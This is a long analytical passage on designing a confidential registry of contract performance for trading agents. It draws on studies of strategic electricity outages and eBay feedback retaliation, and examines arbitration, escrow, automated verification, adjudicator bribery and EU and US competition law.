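According to the recitals of a related regulation on publishing electricity data (Official Journal of the European Union, 2013), traders need to know "where, when and why" plants are unavailable and when they are expected to return. For large users of electricity, *Information relating to the unavailability of consumption units*, an article of the same regulation as kept in UK law, requires reports of unavailability to include the reason.

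Energy law thus requires firms to publish facts about capacity that competition authorities usually want them to keep from rivals. ACER explains that disclosure gives all market players the same information at the same time. Without it, the owner of a broken plant could trade on the news before anyone else knew. Grid operators also use the information to prevent blackouts. A buyer of valves has no comparable need to know about every factory stoppage.

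A published reason may be false, and electricity producers sometimes have a motive to invent a failure. In the Nordic day-ahead auction, all producers in an area receive the same price for a given hour. A firm that closes one plant loses that plant's sales, but it may raise the price it receives for the output of its other plants.

Fogelberg and Lazarczyk (2014), in *Strategic withholding through production failures*, illustrate this with a firm that owns ten units of 100 megawatts each and has no running costs. At €36 per megawatt-hour, closing one unit pays if the price rises above €40, since 900 × 40 = 1,000 × 36. The incentive is stronger for a unit that burns expensive fuel. If one unit costs €30 per megawatt-hour to run and the other nine cost nothing, closing it loses only €600 an hour in profit, which a price rise of about €0.67 would cover.

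Fogelberg and Lazarczyk tested whether Swedish producers acted on this incentive in 2011 and 2012. Producers on the Nordic exchange had to report any change of more than 100 megawatts that lasted over an hour. They collected 1,327 messages about unplanned failures affecting Sweden, of which 464 announced new failures and 863 updated earlier messages.

A simple comparison of prices and failures could mislead, because high prices may lead firms to run their plants so hard that they break. The researchers therefore looked only at price changes that temperature could explain. Cold weather raises prices because many Swedes heat their homes with electricity, but normal winter weather shouldn't break plants built for Scandinavia. They also accounted for the day of the week and the total output that producers had planned.

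| Effect of a 1% price rise | All plants | Oil | Gas | Nuclear and hydro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failure messages | +0.28% | +0.16% | +0.13% | No significant effect |
| New failures | +0.19% | +0.10% | +0.06% | No significant effect |
| Updates on earlier failures | +0.23% | +0.11% | +0.11% | No significant effect |

Oil and gas plants were the expensive ones, so one would expect this pattern if some failures were deliberate. The percentages look small partly because Fogelberg and Lazarczyk added one to each day's count to deal with days that had no messages, and at least 656 of the 731 days had none about oil plants. For the version published in 2019, they used precipitation as well as temperature, and reported that each extra euro on the price increased failure reports by 6.3% for oil and 5.2% for gas.

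The 2014 analysis doesn't fully exclude an innocent explanation. Oil and gas plants run mostly when demand is high, and a plant that is running has more opportunities to fail. The analysis adjusted for total planned output, but not for how many oil and gas plants were in use. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk also suggest that firms may prolong failures more than they invent them, because the effect was larger for updates than for new failures. That difference is too small, given the uncertainty in both estimates, to be strong evidence.

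Studies of other markets also suggest that producers use failures to withhold capacity. Bergler, Heim and Hüschelrath (2017), in *Strategic capacity withholding through failures in the German-Austrian electricity market*, separated strategic from non-strategic failures and found that higher prices increased the amount of expensive capacity out of use. Durmaz, Acar and Kizilkaya (2021), in *Electricity Generation Failures and Capacity Remuneration Mechanism in Turkey*, found strong support for strategic withholding. They also found that a scheme that paid producers for capacity made failures last longer, and they recommend a mechanism to verify that reported failures are genuine.

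German authorities tried this kind of verification after electricity prices reached €936 per megawatt-hour in late 2024, compared with a yearly average of about €79. Bundeskartellamt and Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of the investigation into price peaks in short-term electricity trading* (2025) describes how they checked the five producers most likely to have market power. The Bundeskartellamt, the competition authority, examined the stated reasons plant by plant. If a producer claimed to have reserved a plant to help balance the grid, officials compared the claim with the auction results for that service. They also asked smaller operators how flexibly they could run plants that supply both heat and electricity.

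The authorities found no evidence of false outages, but said they couldn't be absolutely certain about each case because technical and economic causes interact in complex ways. Their result is consistent with the earlier studies, which covered different years and mostly different countries. A statistical pattern across hundreds of failures can also suggest that some were deliberate without showing which ones. But if a national authority with access to internal data can't settle every case, an inspector judging a €210,000 valve order probably can't either.

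The electricity studies show why a registry shouldn't rely on a seller's own account of its failure. They don't measure whether published reasons help firms collude, because a firm can profit from withholding on its own. Valve makers also have a different motive. Birch would report a false outage to protect its reputation while selling to someone else, not to change a price that every valve maker receives.

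### No reasons, a list or an excused mark

A registry could leave reasons out, publish a code from a closed list, or publish only whether the adjudicator excused the breach. In the last design, the adjudicator would record the reason but keep it sealed.

| What happened | No reasons | Closed list | Excused-or-unexcused mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch sold more valves than it could make | Breached | No stock | Unexcused |
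| A machine broke at Birch's plant | Breached | Plant outage | Excused |
| Dunmore didn't pay for the first batch | Breached | Buyer's breach | Excused |
| Birch sold the valves to another builder | Breached | Better offer | Unexcused |

Leaving reasons out of the record protects sellers' secrets best and gives cheats no chance to record a false excuse. It works well where accidents are rare. Where they are common, honest sellers are punished for accidents, and buyers eventually stop taking a breach seriously.

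A closed list of reasons is hard to justify in the valve market. The buyer mainly needs to know whether Birch is to blame, and most of the other detail would help Alder more than the buyer. If nobody checks the codes, the list may be worse than recording no reasons, because Birch could falsely report a "plant outage" with little risk to itself.

The excused mark shows buyers whether a failure was excused, which is the distinction that matters for deterrence. The adjudicator could keep the text of the reason private and publish a fingerprint of it, so that nobody could change the reason later. As with the contract identifier, the fingerprint would be computed from the text and a secret random value. The adjudicator could reveal the text for an appeal or an official investigation.

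A trustee with access to the sealed reasons could look for suspicious patterns, much as the electricity researchers did. Suppose Birch had six excused outages in a year, five of them in the quarter of the year when valve prices were highest. If outages happened independently and at random, five or more of the six would fall in that quarter about once in 215 cases. This wouldn't prove that Birch had lied, because machines may break more often when a busy plant runs at full speed, but it would justify a visit to the plant.

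Even marking a breach as excused or unexcused reveals something about the reason. Suppose 100 breaches consist of 30 plant outages, 25 stock shortages, 15 input cost rises, 20 better offers and 10 buyer's breaches, and the rules excuse only outages and buyer's breaches. A rival that sees "excused" can raise its estimate of the chance of an outage from 30% to 75%. If it sees "unexcused", the chance that the seller broke the contract because of higher input costs or a better offer rises from 35% to 58%. When a seller breaks a contract for either of those reasons, the contract price was probably low compared with current costs or prices.

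Other entries can reveal why a delivery was excused. Payment is a separate commitment, so if Dunmore hadn't paid, the record would also contain a "breached" entry for Dunmore. If there is no such entry, the delivery must have been excused because of an outage. Several excused deliveries in the same week would suggest that the outage was serious. Accepting more kinds of excuse, such as strikes, customs delays and failures by suppliers, would make the cause harder to guess but would also give cheats more excuses to try.

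The registry could go further and count an excused breach as "honored". Rivals would no longer see outages, and an honest seller would keep a clean record. However, a buyer whose factory is idle loses the same amount whether or not the seller had a good excuse, and Birch's record would look perfect even if its old machines ruined one order in five. If the registry instead published quarterly totals of honored, excused and unexcused contracts, buyers would see how often Birch failed to deliver, but Alder would not learn which day the machines broke down.

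## How a disputed performance can be judged without publishing the terms

An adjudicator must decide that a breach occurred before it can excuse one. An inspector can observe that a lorry unloaded 4,000 valves at a customer's gate on 2 June, but whether the seller honored its contract depends on what the contract promised. If the parties agree on whether the seller honored it, nobody else has to read the terms, but if they disagree, someone must compare the delivery with at least some of the terms.

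Suppose Fenwick, the crane maker, buys 4,000 valves from Birch at €50 each. The valves arrive on the due date, 2 June. Fenwick's cranes run at 250 bar, and 300 of the valves leak when Fenwick tests them at that pressure. Fenwick wants a €15,000 refund. Birch tests the same 300 valves at 210 bar and none of them leak. The contract requires valves that hold "the working pressure". The attached data sheet lists 210 bar, but Fenwick's agent mentioned 250 bar while negotiating. Both tests are accurate, so more testing won't settle the dispute.

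Stone (2026) makes the same distinction for software in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents. A signed log can prove that an agent took certain actions, but not that those actions were what the client ordered. Stone says that about 40% of cases in Kleros, a decentralized arbitration service, concern unclear specifications, but cites no source for the figure.

Birch and Fenwick could use any of four procedures to produce the entry.

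| Procedure | Who sees the price and quantity | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties sign the outcome | Birch and Fenwick | The outcome they agreed on |
| A private arbitrator decides | Birch, Fenwick and, if the dispute requires it, the arbitrator | The verdict |
| Escrow pays unless the buyer objects in time | Birch and Fenwick; the escrow holder sees the payment, and an arbitrator may see both | The outcome, and also the payment if the escrow is on a public blockchain |
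| A program checks the delivery | Birch, Fenwick and the program | Whether the delivery passed |

### When both parties sign

Joint signatures add almost no overhead. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for trade between agents, produces a record signed by both parties, with references to the escrow payment, the delivery confirmation and the release of the money. The public entry would have to omit the payment references, since they can be used to find the price.

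This procedure can't settle the valve dispute, since Birch won't sign "breached" and Fenwick won't sign "honored". If the registry publishes nothing without both signatures, Birch can keep any breach off its record by refusing to sign. If the registry treats a missing signature as a breach, Fenwick can demand a discount in return for signing.

Even when both parties sign, the entry may be false. A supply contract also includes a promise to pay, so Birch could threaten to report Fenwick as a bad payer unless Fenwick signs "honored". Evidence from online markets suggests that such threats work.

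Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and each rating appeared immediately. In *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels analysed 700,000 sales in seven countries from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a negative, neutral or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer's rating was negative, but took three days if it was positive. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

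Buyers who expected retaliation probably kept quiet. Only 1.4% of buyers' ratings in a sample from eBay's American site were negative, neutral or withdrawn, but Bolton and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay purchases.

Two other sites hid each rating until it was too late to retaliate. On Brazil's MercadoLivre, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or withdrawn, though Brazilian buyers may have had more to complain about. RentACoder, a marketplace for programmers, allows a better comparison because it switched to hidden ratings in 2005. After the switch, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating did not change significantly.

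Bolton and colleagues also tested the rules on 192 students, who traded for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for a seller's product, and the seller chose its quality after learning the price. Buyers always paid, so a seller had no honest reason to rate one negatively. Under eBay's rules, trading created 47% of the maximum possible value. Adding a second rating, which only buyers could give and sellers couldn't see before rating the buyer, raised that value by 27%, to about 60%. Hiding both sides' ratings until both had decided raised it by 16%, but this increase could be due to chance. For the same quality, buyers who left a rating were about eight percentage points more likely to make it negative or neutral under either new rule than under eBay's.

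A contract registry could ask each agent for a sealed report and open both together. If the reports matched, it would publish the outcome; otherwise, it would open a dispute. Birch could no longer wait to see Fenwick's report before writing its own, but it could still threaten Fenwick in advance. Letting a bank confirm whether Fenwick had paid would weaken that threat. The eBay evidence concerns people, some of whom may have retaliated in anger. A software agent might retaliate only when doing so benefits it, or it might retaliate every time, within seconds.

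### A private arbitrator

Birch and Fenwick could send the contract, their messages and both test reports to an arbitrator who promises to keep them confidential. If the arbitrator decides that Fenwick's 250 bar was part of the deal, the registry publishes "breached, by the seller" and nothing about pressure, price or quantity.

The arbitrator may not need the whole contract. At signing, the parties can compute a separate fingerprint for each clause, mixing in a different secret number each time, and sign the list of fingerprints. Fenwick can later reveal the pressure clause and prove that it belongs to the contract while keeping the price clause secret. The award doesn't have to mention the price either. If 7.5% of the valves failed, the arbitrator can order a refund of 7.5% and leave the parties to calculate the amount, €15,000. Stone's draft similarly expresses a divided award as fractions,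 such as 30% to the buyer and 70% to the seller.

Sometimes the price is evidence. If Birch usually charges €42 for a 210-bar valve and €50 for a 250-bar one, a price of €50 suggests that Fenwick ordered the stronger valve. Fenwick would then want the arbitrator to see the price.

This procedure can handle vague promises and disputes about quality, but it takes time and money. Stone proposes a filing fee of 10% of the contract's value, between $50 and $1,000 for larger contracts. The registry should keep the fee private, because a $400 fee would reveal that the contract is worth $4,000. An agent that sells translations for two cents each couldn't afford such a fee.

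An arbitrator also needs evidence. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* warns that records of trades between agents may be incomplete, differ between the parties or not exist. If neither agent kept the message about 250 bar, the arbitrator may never find out what they agreed.

### Escrow and a deadline for objections

Fenwick could instead pay the €200,000 into escrow before Birch ships the valves. Fenwick then has, say, 14 days after delivery to object. If it doesn't object, Birch gets the money and the registry records "honored". Tomašev and colleagues propose a version in which the seller posts a bond before starting work and a buyer that objects must match it. If a program can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

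Escrow saves work because someone has to read the terms only when a buyer objects. The valve dispute would still go to an arbitrator, since escrow provides no way to judge performance. Holding €200,000 for 14 days costs about €930 at an interest rate of 1% a month, plus the escrow holder's fee.

If a valve starts leaking after six weeks, the deadline for objections has already passed. Fenwick may also miss the deadline because its agent was offline, or let it pass because objecting would cost more than the defect. The registry could therefore mark contracts that draw no objection "unchallenged" instead of "honored", so that buyers know nobody confirmed the quality. Tomašev and colleagues also propose lowering a seller's reputation for an error discovered after the deadline, even though the escrow has already paid out.

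Who reports the delivery also matters. In the *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), another escrow design, the seller's order system determines whether the seller delivered and how much the buyer can get back. An arbiter who hears objections is optional, and without one, Birch's software would decide whether Birch had kept its promise.

### A program that checks committed terms

A program can decide some cases without showing the terms to any outsider:

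1. Birch and Fenwick write their promises as tests, such as "4,000 valves by 2 June" and "no more than 0.1% leak at 250 bar".
2. They register a fingerprint of these tests, computed with a secret random number.
3. After delivery, an inspection company signs its measurements.
4. The program checks that the tests match the fingerprint and that the measurements pass them. It then publishes the outcome.

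The program could run in an enclave, or Birch could run it and provide a zero-knowledge proof of the result. Checking one delivery would take little computation. Most of the effort goes into writing precise tests, which in this case would have forced the parties to agree on a pressure before signing. Stone expects that agents will need software to turn ordinary language into tests. Without it, automatic checks would resolve too few disputes, and transactions under $10 couldn't cover the cost of resolving the rest.

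The parties must also fix the terms before the work begins. An early version of the ERC-8004 agent registry identified each job by a fingerprint of data that didn't exist until the work was done. A contributor to the Ethereum developers' forum pointed out that a seller could have an easier job validated and use the result to collect payment for a harder one, and suggested giving each job an identifier in advance.

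*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money, can serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. In its example, the seller of a computing job can submit a cryptographic proof of completion. Even without such a proof, a program can settle some disputes about computing. In AgentChain, which its developers describe on the Ethereum forum, the two sides divide the disputed computation into eight parts, find the first part on which they disagree and divide that again, until they reach a single step, which the program checks. For a job with four billion steps, 11 rounds are enough, because 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion.

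This works because each step has one correct result. It can't settle whether a market analysis is helpful, because there is no single step at which an analysis becomes unhelpful. A report can have the right length and format but reach a foolish conclusion, and a valve can pass its pressure test but stick in cold weather. Stone lets the parties mark a term for human review, which sends any dispute about it to arbitrators.

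### False complaints

Fenwick could also invent a defect. Let e be the chance that the adjudicator wrongly upholds a false complaint, R the refund Fenwick would get, and b the fee it loses if the complaint fails. A false complaint doesn't pay if

(1−e)b ≥ eR.

With e = 10% and R = €15,000, the fee must be at least €1,667, so Stone's $1,000 cap would be too low. Under Stone's rules, a buyer who wins gets the fee back. A buyer who loses forfeits all of it if the complaint was frivolous but only half if the complaint brought new evidence, so an honest buyer risks less by complaining when the case is uncertain.

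Under another proposal on the Ethereum forum, an agent that reports a failure posts a bond, the accused agent posts a matching bond if it contests the report, and the winner takes both. The bond must then be at least eR/(1−2e), or €1,875, because a successful liar also wins the other side's bond. If the adjudicator is wrong 40% of the time, the required bond rises to €30,000, so bonds can't make up for an unreliable adjudicator.

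The record also lets a buyer threaten a seller with a false complaint. In the earlier example, a breach would cost Birch €45,000 in future trade. With a 10% chance of a wrong verdict, a false complaint would cost Birch an average of €6,000, including the refund. Birch might therefore pay Fenwick several thousand euros to drop a complaint, even though Birch would probably win. Bolton and colleagues heard from eBay traders about buyers who threatened bad feedback in this way, though they considered buyers' misconduct a smaller problem than sellers'.

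### Biased or bribed adjudicators

A seller that deserves to lose has even more reason to influence the verdict. If the 300 valves really were defective, hiding the breach would save Birch €60,000, counting €45,000 in future trade and the €15,000 refund. An adjudicator that earns €2,000 a month and has a discount factor of 0.9 would lose future earnings worth only €18,000 if the registry dismissed it, so it could profit from a €30,000 bribe even if it was certain to be caught.

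*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, considers systems in which an evaluator agent inspects the work before the escrow pays. It describes how a seller can bribe the evaluator, secretly operate it, fill the pool with evaluators under false identities, or interfere with the assignment so that the seller's own evaluator gets the case.

Stone would draw arbitrators at random, using a method that neither party can steer and anyone can check. Birch would then have to bribe two members of a three-person panel instead of one arbitrator. A panel helps less against false identities, because an attacker who uses them to control 30% of the pool still has a 22% chance of controlling the majority of a panel. Somebody therefore has to check who the arbitrators are. In Stone's draft, this would be SwarmSync, Stone's own company, so users would have to trust its choices.

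If Birch appears in ten disputes a year and Fenwick in one, an arbitrator whom the parties choose may favour Birch to get more cases, even without a bribe. An AI arbitrator has no career to advance, but Reid and colleagues note that language models can react to small changes in wording and often misstate their confidence. Fenwick might win just because its agent phrased the complaint more effectively.

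### Pending cases and appeals

While a dispute is open, the registry must decide what to tell other buyers. If it marks the contract "breached" straight away, even a false complaint harms Birch. A public "disputed" label does less harm but still gives a false complainant some power over Birch. If the registry publishes nothing, a seller that has cheated can keep taking orders until the verdict.

The forum proposal for bonded reports keeps each report pending during a short challenge period. Some delay is acceptable, but with the earlier figures, a delay of more than about 3.8 months would make it profitable for Birch to divert Dunmore's valves. The verdict and any appeal should therefore be finished within that time.

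If readers can only ask yes-or-no questions, the registry can often answer without revealing an open dispute. Suppose Birch has honored 96 of 99 decided contracts, and the Fenwick case is the hundredth. The final total will be 96 or 97, so the answer to "Has Birch honored at least 95 of its last 100 contracts?" is yes either way. If Birch had honored only 94, the registry would have to answer "uncertain", which would reveal the dispute.

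Appeals can correct honest mistakes. Suppose each arbitrator has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A panel of three that decides by majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If every case then goes to five new arbitrators, and four of them must agree to overturn the result, the error rate falls to about 0.3%. Stone proposes panels of these sizes. But if all the arbitrators run on the same language model, they may all misread "the working pressure" in the same way, and the appeal may change little.

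### Correcting an entry

Sellers that have made up for a mistake will want the registry to remove the record of it. eBay once let traders withdraw negative ratings if both sides agreed. This gave a trader who received a bad rating a reason to give one in return, then offer to withdraw it if the other trader did the same.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, looked for this behaviour in 573,567 eBay sales from June 2007. After a negative rating from the buyer, sellers who had retaliated asked for a mutual withdrawal in 39% of cases, while sellers who had left no rating asked in 16%. But the retaliating sellers' requests succeeded less often. The researchers suspect that buyers who felt mistreated refused on principle, even though they then kept a bad rating too.

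*Fixing feedback revision rules in online markets* (Bolton, Breuer and colleagues, 2023) describes a later laboratory experiment that compared three rules. Participants traded for 60 rounds, and both buyers and sellers could cheat.

| Final behaviour | Positive rating with no withdrawal | Positive rating with mutual withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivered nothing of value | 8% | 49% |
| Buyer didn't pay | 11% | 50% |

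Under the third rule, the two traders could agree to reopen their ratings, but each then decided alone whether to change the rating it had given. The distortion disappeared, and buyers paid more often than when no changes were possible. A registry should likewise never let Birch and Fenwick cancel each other's breaches in a single deal. The adjudicator could correct each entry separately and add a note if Birch had replaced the faulty valves.

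In Stone's draft, nobody can delete a ruling, and a later valid ruling takes precedence over an earlier one. This prevents the registry from secretly changing its record, but anyone who sees every ruling also learns that Birch was once found in breach. The registry could show buyers only the current outcome and let auditors see the earlier ones.

### Auditing secret verdicts

An outsider who sees only the verdict "breached" can't tell whether the arbitrator misread the contract, ignored a test report or took a bribe. Birch and Fenwick can check the reasoning if they receive it, but the loser has a motive to call any verdict unfair and the winner to defend it.

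If the registry assigns cases at random, published verdicts can help show whether an arbitrator favors one side. Suppose sellers win half of all disputes but 65 of the 100 that one arbitrator decides. That is three standard errors above the average, so it is unlikely to be chance. This check doesn't require the contract terms, but it can't show which verdicts were wrong, and it wouldn't detect an arbitrator that took a single large bribe.

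A second arbitrator, acting as an auditor, could also re-examine a random sample of the sealed files. If 5% of an arbitrator's verdicts are dishonest and the auditor recognizes every one it reads, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Auditing one file in ten has only a 10% chance of finding a single bribe, so the penalty would have to exceed €600,000 to deter an arbitrator from accepting €60,000. The auditor should therefore also examine all cases with large refunds, and any in which the same seller keeps winning before the same arbitrator.

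The first arbitrator must commit to its reasons before it knows which files the auditor will choose. Stone's rulings do this by including a fingerprint of the reasoning. Each audit also exposes the terms to one more person. Blacking out the parties' names, as the cotton tribunal did, and giving each auditor only a few files would limit the damage from a leak.

An auditor can also test an AI arbitrator by running the same model on the same file again with the parties' names swapped or the complaint reworded. If the verdict changes, something other than the merits of the case is affecting it, but a verdict that stays the same may still be wrong.

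Audits don't do everything that published reasons do. Other crane makers may keep writing "the working pressure" into their contracts because they never hear about Fenwick's dispute. Once a quarter, the registry could publish general rules from its decisions without naming the cases. One such rule might be that a pressure the buyer states before signing overrides the data sheet.

### What is available in 2026

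Firms can already name a conventional arbitrator in their contracts. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the American Arbitration Association's international division released an optional AI arbitrator in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the association's claim that the AI arbitrator shortens a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. Even 45 days would fit within the 3.8 months in the Birch example. The association's rival JAMS offers AI transcription and guidelines for cases about AI systems, but no AI arbitrator.

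Using AI to write a decision may give the losing party grounds to challenge it. In LaPaglia v. Valve, the plaintiff accused an arbitrator of exceeding his authority, partly by using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. The association's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent human judgment and to tell the parties which AI tools they use.

The association has also launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the protocol lets agents find the legal terms of a transaction and attach a fingerprint of those terms to the payment. It doesn't address a model's mistakes or whether an agent had authority to sign. Its connections to arbitration and escrow are optional. The Legal Context Protocol website says that awards under the association's commercial rules are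 enforceable in more than 170 countries. That is an advantage over a verdict recognized only by a program. The protocol is designed not to preserve private terms, so Birch and Fenwick would have to keep their own copies.

An earlier draft, Agent Legal Context, would let the vendor set a value below which fixed rules settle disputes automatically. For larger disputes, a human-led process would have to be available.

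Most procedures built for agents are less established. Stone's procedure is one company's draft, not an internet standard, and its first version excludes consumer disputes and cross-border trade. AgentChain's developers have shown its link to ERC-8004 on a test network. AgentBond, from another team on the same forum, is also on a test network. Its three reviewers compare the client's request with the agent's script and output, and two of them can decide the case. The reviewers see the job, so the parties would need to trust them with any confidential terms.

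Chargebacks911 has warned that Visa, Mastercard and American Express are introducing payments by AI agents without adequate rules for disputes and liability, according to The Paypers. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services, so it has an interest in saying so.

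## What competition law allows

The closest European precedent for a shared performance log is *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), a case about Spanish lenders who wanted to share a register of how borrowers had repaid their debts. The European Court of Justice held that such a register doesn't normally restrict competition if it meets three conditions. Whether an agent log meets these conditions depends mostly on whom its entries describe and who reads them.

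### The Spanish credit register

In May 1998, Asnef-Equifax asked Spain's competition tribunal for permission to run the register. The tribunal granted it in 1999 for five years. It required the company to admit all financial institutions on equal terms for a fee, and to keep information about the lenders secret. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the decision, and a Spanish court annulled it. On appeal, Spain's Supreme Court asked the European Court how to interpret Article 81 of the EC Treaty, which is now Article 101.

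Besides unpaid debts and insolvencies, the register recorded each borrower's identity and line of business, along with outstanding balances, collateral and guarantees.

Ausbanc argued that the lenders were exchanging business secrets and that, without risk in each decision, they would all respond to a loan applicant in the same way. The Court replied that the main purpose of such a register is to show lenders how borrowers have repaid their debts, which makes repayment easier to predict and can reduce defaults. The register was therefore not a restriction by object, and the Spanish courts had to examine its effects.

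The Court expected some of those effects to be good. A lender that can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones charges all of them for the risk. Suppose half of all borrowers default 2% of the time and the other half 10%, and a lender recovers nothing after a default and has no other costs. Without information about borrowers, it has to charge everyone about 6.4% to break even. With a register, it can charge the safe borrowers 2.0% and the risky ones 11.1%. If the safe borrowers won't pay more than 5%, they will borrow only if the register exists.

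A register also makes it easier for a borrower to change banks, because other banks can see that it pays on time. New lenders can enter the market more easily for the same reason.

The Court concluded that a register of this kind doesn't, in principle, have the effect of restricting competition, provided that:

- the market is not highly concentrated;
- the system does not let anyone identify the lenders;
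- the terms of access and use do not discriminate between financial institutions, in law or in fact.

Concentration matters because a few large lenders could use certain exchanges of information to work out one another's market position and strategy. In a market with many lenders, the same exchange may be neutral or even helpful. Spain's Supreme Court had described the Spanish market as fragmented, and the European Court left the Supreme Court to verify that. Hiding the lenders' identities has a similar purpose, and the European Court specified that the register must not reveal them even indirectly.

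Ausbanc also feared that lenders would boycott certain borrowers. The Court answered that the register's existence alone did not imply a boycott, since each lender could still decide for itself how to treat a risky applicant. Borrowers could check their entries and have mistakes corrected under Spanish data protection rules, which the Court treated as separate from competition law.

Even a register that restricted competition could qualify for an exemption. Consumers in the market would have to benefit as a group, but some borrowers might still pay more or get no loan.

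### Applying the conditions to sellers

The Spanish lenders used the register to learn about their customers. According to the Court, it could reduce uncertainty about whether an applicant would default, but not about "the risks of competition". A delivery record is different because Alder would learn about a competitor if it read that Birch had missed a deadline. The record would also have to identify Birch to be useful to buyers, whereas the Spanish register could be useful without identifying the lenders.

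The analogy works better if only the equipment builders can read the record. The builders would then correspond to the lenders, and the valve makers to the borrowers. The condition about identity would protect the builders, so an entry could state that Birch had delivered late but not that the customer was Dunmore. Competing builders could not use the record to see where the others buy their parts. The condition about concentration would also apply to the builders, because they would be exchanging the information. There are about forty of them, although the market for one product, such as tractors, might have only a few.

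This is an inference, because the Court had no reason to consider what would happen if borrowers competed with each other and also read the register. Because the log covers only three valve makers, one builder that passed entries to Alder could do a lot of damage.

Supporters of a public log can also cite the European Commission's view that information is usually not commercially sensitive if firms have made it public for legitimate reasons and all competitors and customers can readily get it. But the Commission doesn't regard information as readily available just because someone could collect it by asking customers. Birch's late delivery to Dunmore would become public only because the log published it. The argument therefore depends on whether publishing it to everyone is legitimate, and the registry would have to show that buyers need a public log rather than one that only they can read.

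### Excluding a firm from the database

A shared record can also harm competition by limiting who can use it. The European Commission gives the example of a customer database that covers much of a market, where some competitors get access late or not at all and so have less information than the members. It cites its 2022 decision on Insurance Ireland, in which the firms taking part in an information exchange accounted for 98% of the market.

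If 39 of the 40 builders shared a record of valve deliveries and refused to admit Fenwick, they would lose little coverage. Fenwick would have to choose suppliers without its competitors' information, and might order from a seller they had all learned to avoid.

The registry may charge a fee that is fair, transparent and the same for everyone, and may require members to contribute their own data. Its admission rules should be objective and public. In the Spanish case, the Court also thought access to the register could affect whether lenders from other countries did business in Spain.

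The Commission recognizes that some exchanges, such as credit registers, are useful only if they cover a large part of the market, so high coverage is not wrong in itself. But a more useful register also does more harm to a firm that can't use it.

The registry could probably admit all builders, refuse a rival such as Alder, and still meet the Court's condition of equal access if it admitted firms according to what they want to do with the record. The judgment doesn't address this case, but the Court required equal access because lenders needed the information to judge the risk of lending. Alder doesn't need Birch's record to sell valves. If it wants to buy valves from Birch, it does need the record and should get the same answer as any other buyer, for instance through a clean team.

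### Sharing only what is indispensable

A log that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if it meets four requirements. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The log must not impose restrictions that the benefit doesn't require, and it must not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

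The rule about unnecessary restrictions would largely determine the design of the log. The firms have to prove that both what they exchange and how they exchange it are the least restrictive means of getting the benefit. In the Commission's example, firms that want to compare their efficiency generally don't need each other's individual figures, because an industry ranking would do.

A buyer choosing between Alder and Birch can't use an industry average, so the seller's name is indispensable. Naming the customer is harder to justify if the registry has already checked that the customer is real. The exact due date may not be necessary either, if a quarterly total would warn buyers just as well. Letting rivals read the record is hardest to defend, since the record would protect buyers just as well if only they could read it.

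Better privacy technology may therefore make a public log harder to justify. If a seller can cheaply prove to a buyer that it honored 95 of its last 100 contracts, publishing all 100 outcomes is no longer the least restrictive method. A registry could reply that the proofs are too immature or expensive for its market. That argument is reasonable today, because the private systems for agents are still prototypes.

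In the Commission's example of a more sensitive exchange, producers of essential medical products want to share data on demand, stocks and capacity during a shortage. The Commission suggests that a consultancy collect the data and return only combined figures, and that producers outside the trade association also be able to take part. If the producers must exchange more, they should document what they share, avoid discussing prices and stop when the shortage is no longer urgent.

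Firms that cite the benefits of an information exchange to avoid the label of restriction by object must demonstrate those benefits. The benefits must also be relevant, specific to the exchange, and large enough to create reasonable doubt that the exchange is sufficiently harmful to competition. The Commission takes this test from a 2023 judgment about the bank HSBC. If the benefits meet it, the authority has to examine the exchange's actual or likely effects by comparing the market with what it would be like without the exchange.

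### American law without guidelines

American firms have less official guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* (2026), the agencies said the guidelines did not reflect later court rulings and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal.

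The old guidelines contained a safety zone, described in Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* (2026). The agencies would not challenge a collaboration if it and its participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The three valve makers would not have qualified, because they hold the whole market. Eight of the forty builders would just have qualified if all forty were the same size. But eight builders would include fewer than three regular customers of each valve maker, so their record would be too sparse to be much use.

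In February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments by 24 April on what a replacement should cover, and named information and data sharing as one possible topic. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, noted in *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) that the agencies hadn't said whether or when they would issue new guidance. In July they were still revising the guidelines, according to *The Prompt* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. As of December 2026, they appear not to have published even a draft.

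Several of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted wanted to bring back safe harbors, which are clear limits within which firms know they are unlikely to face a challenge. One asked the agencies to revive a 1996 policy statement on health care. It had a safe harbor for exchanges of information, and lawyers had relied on it in many other industries.

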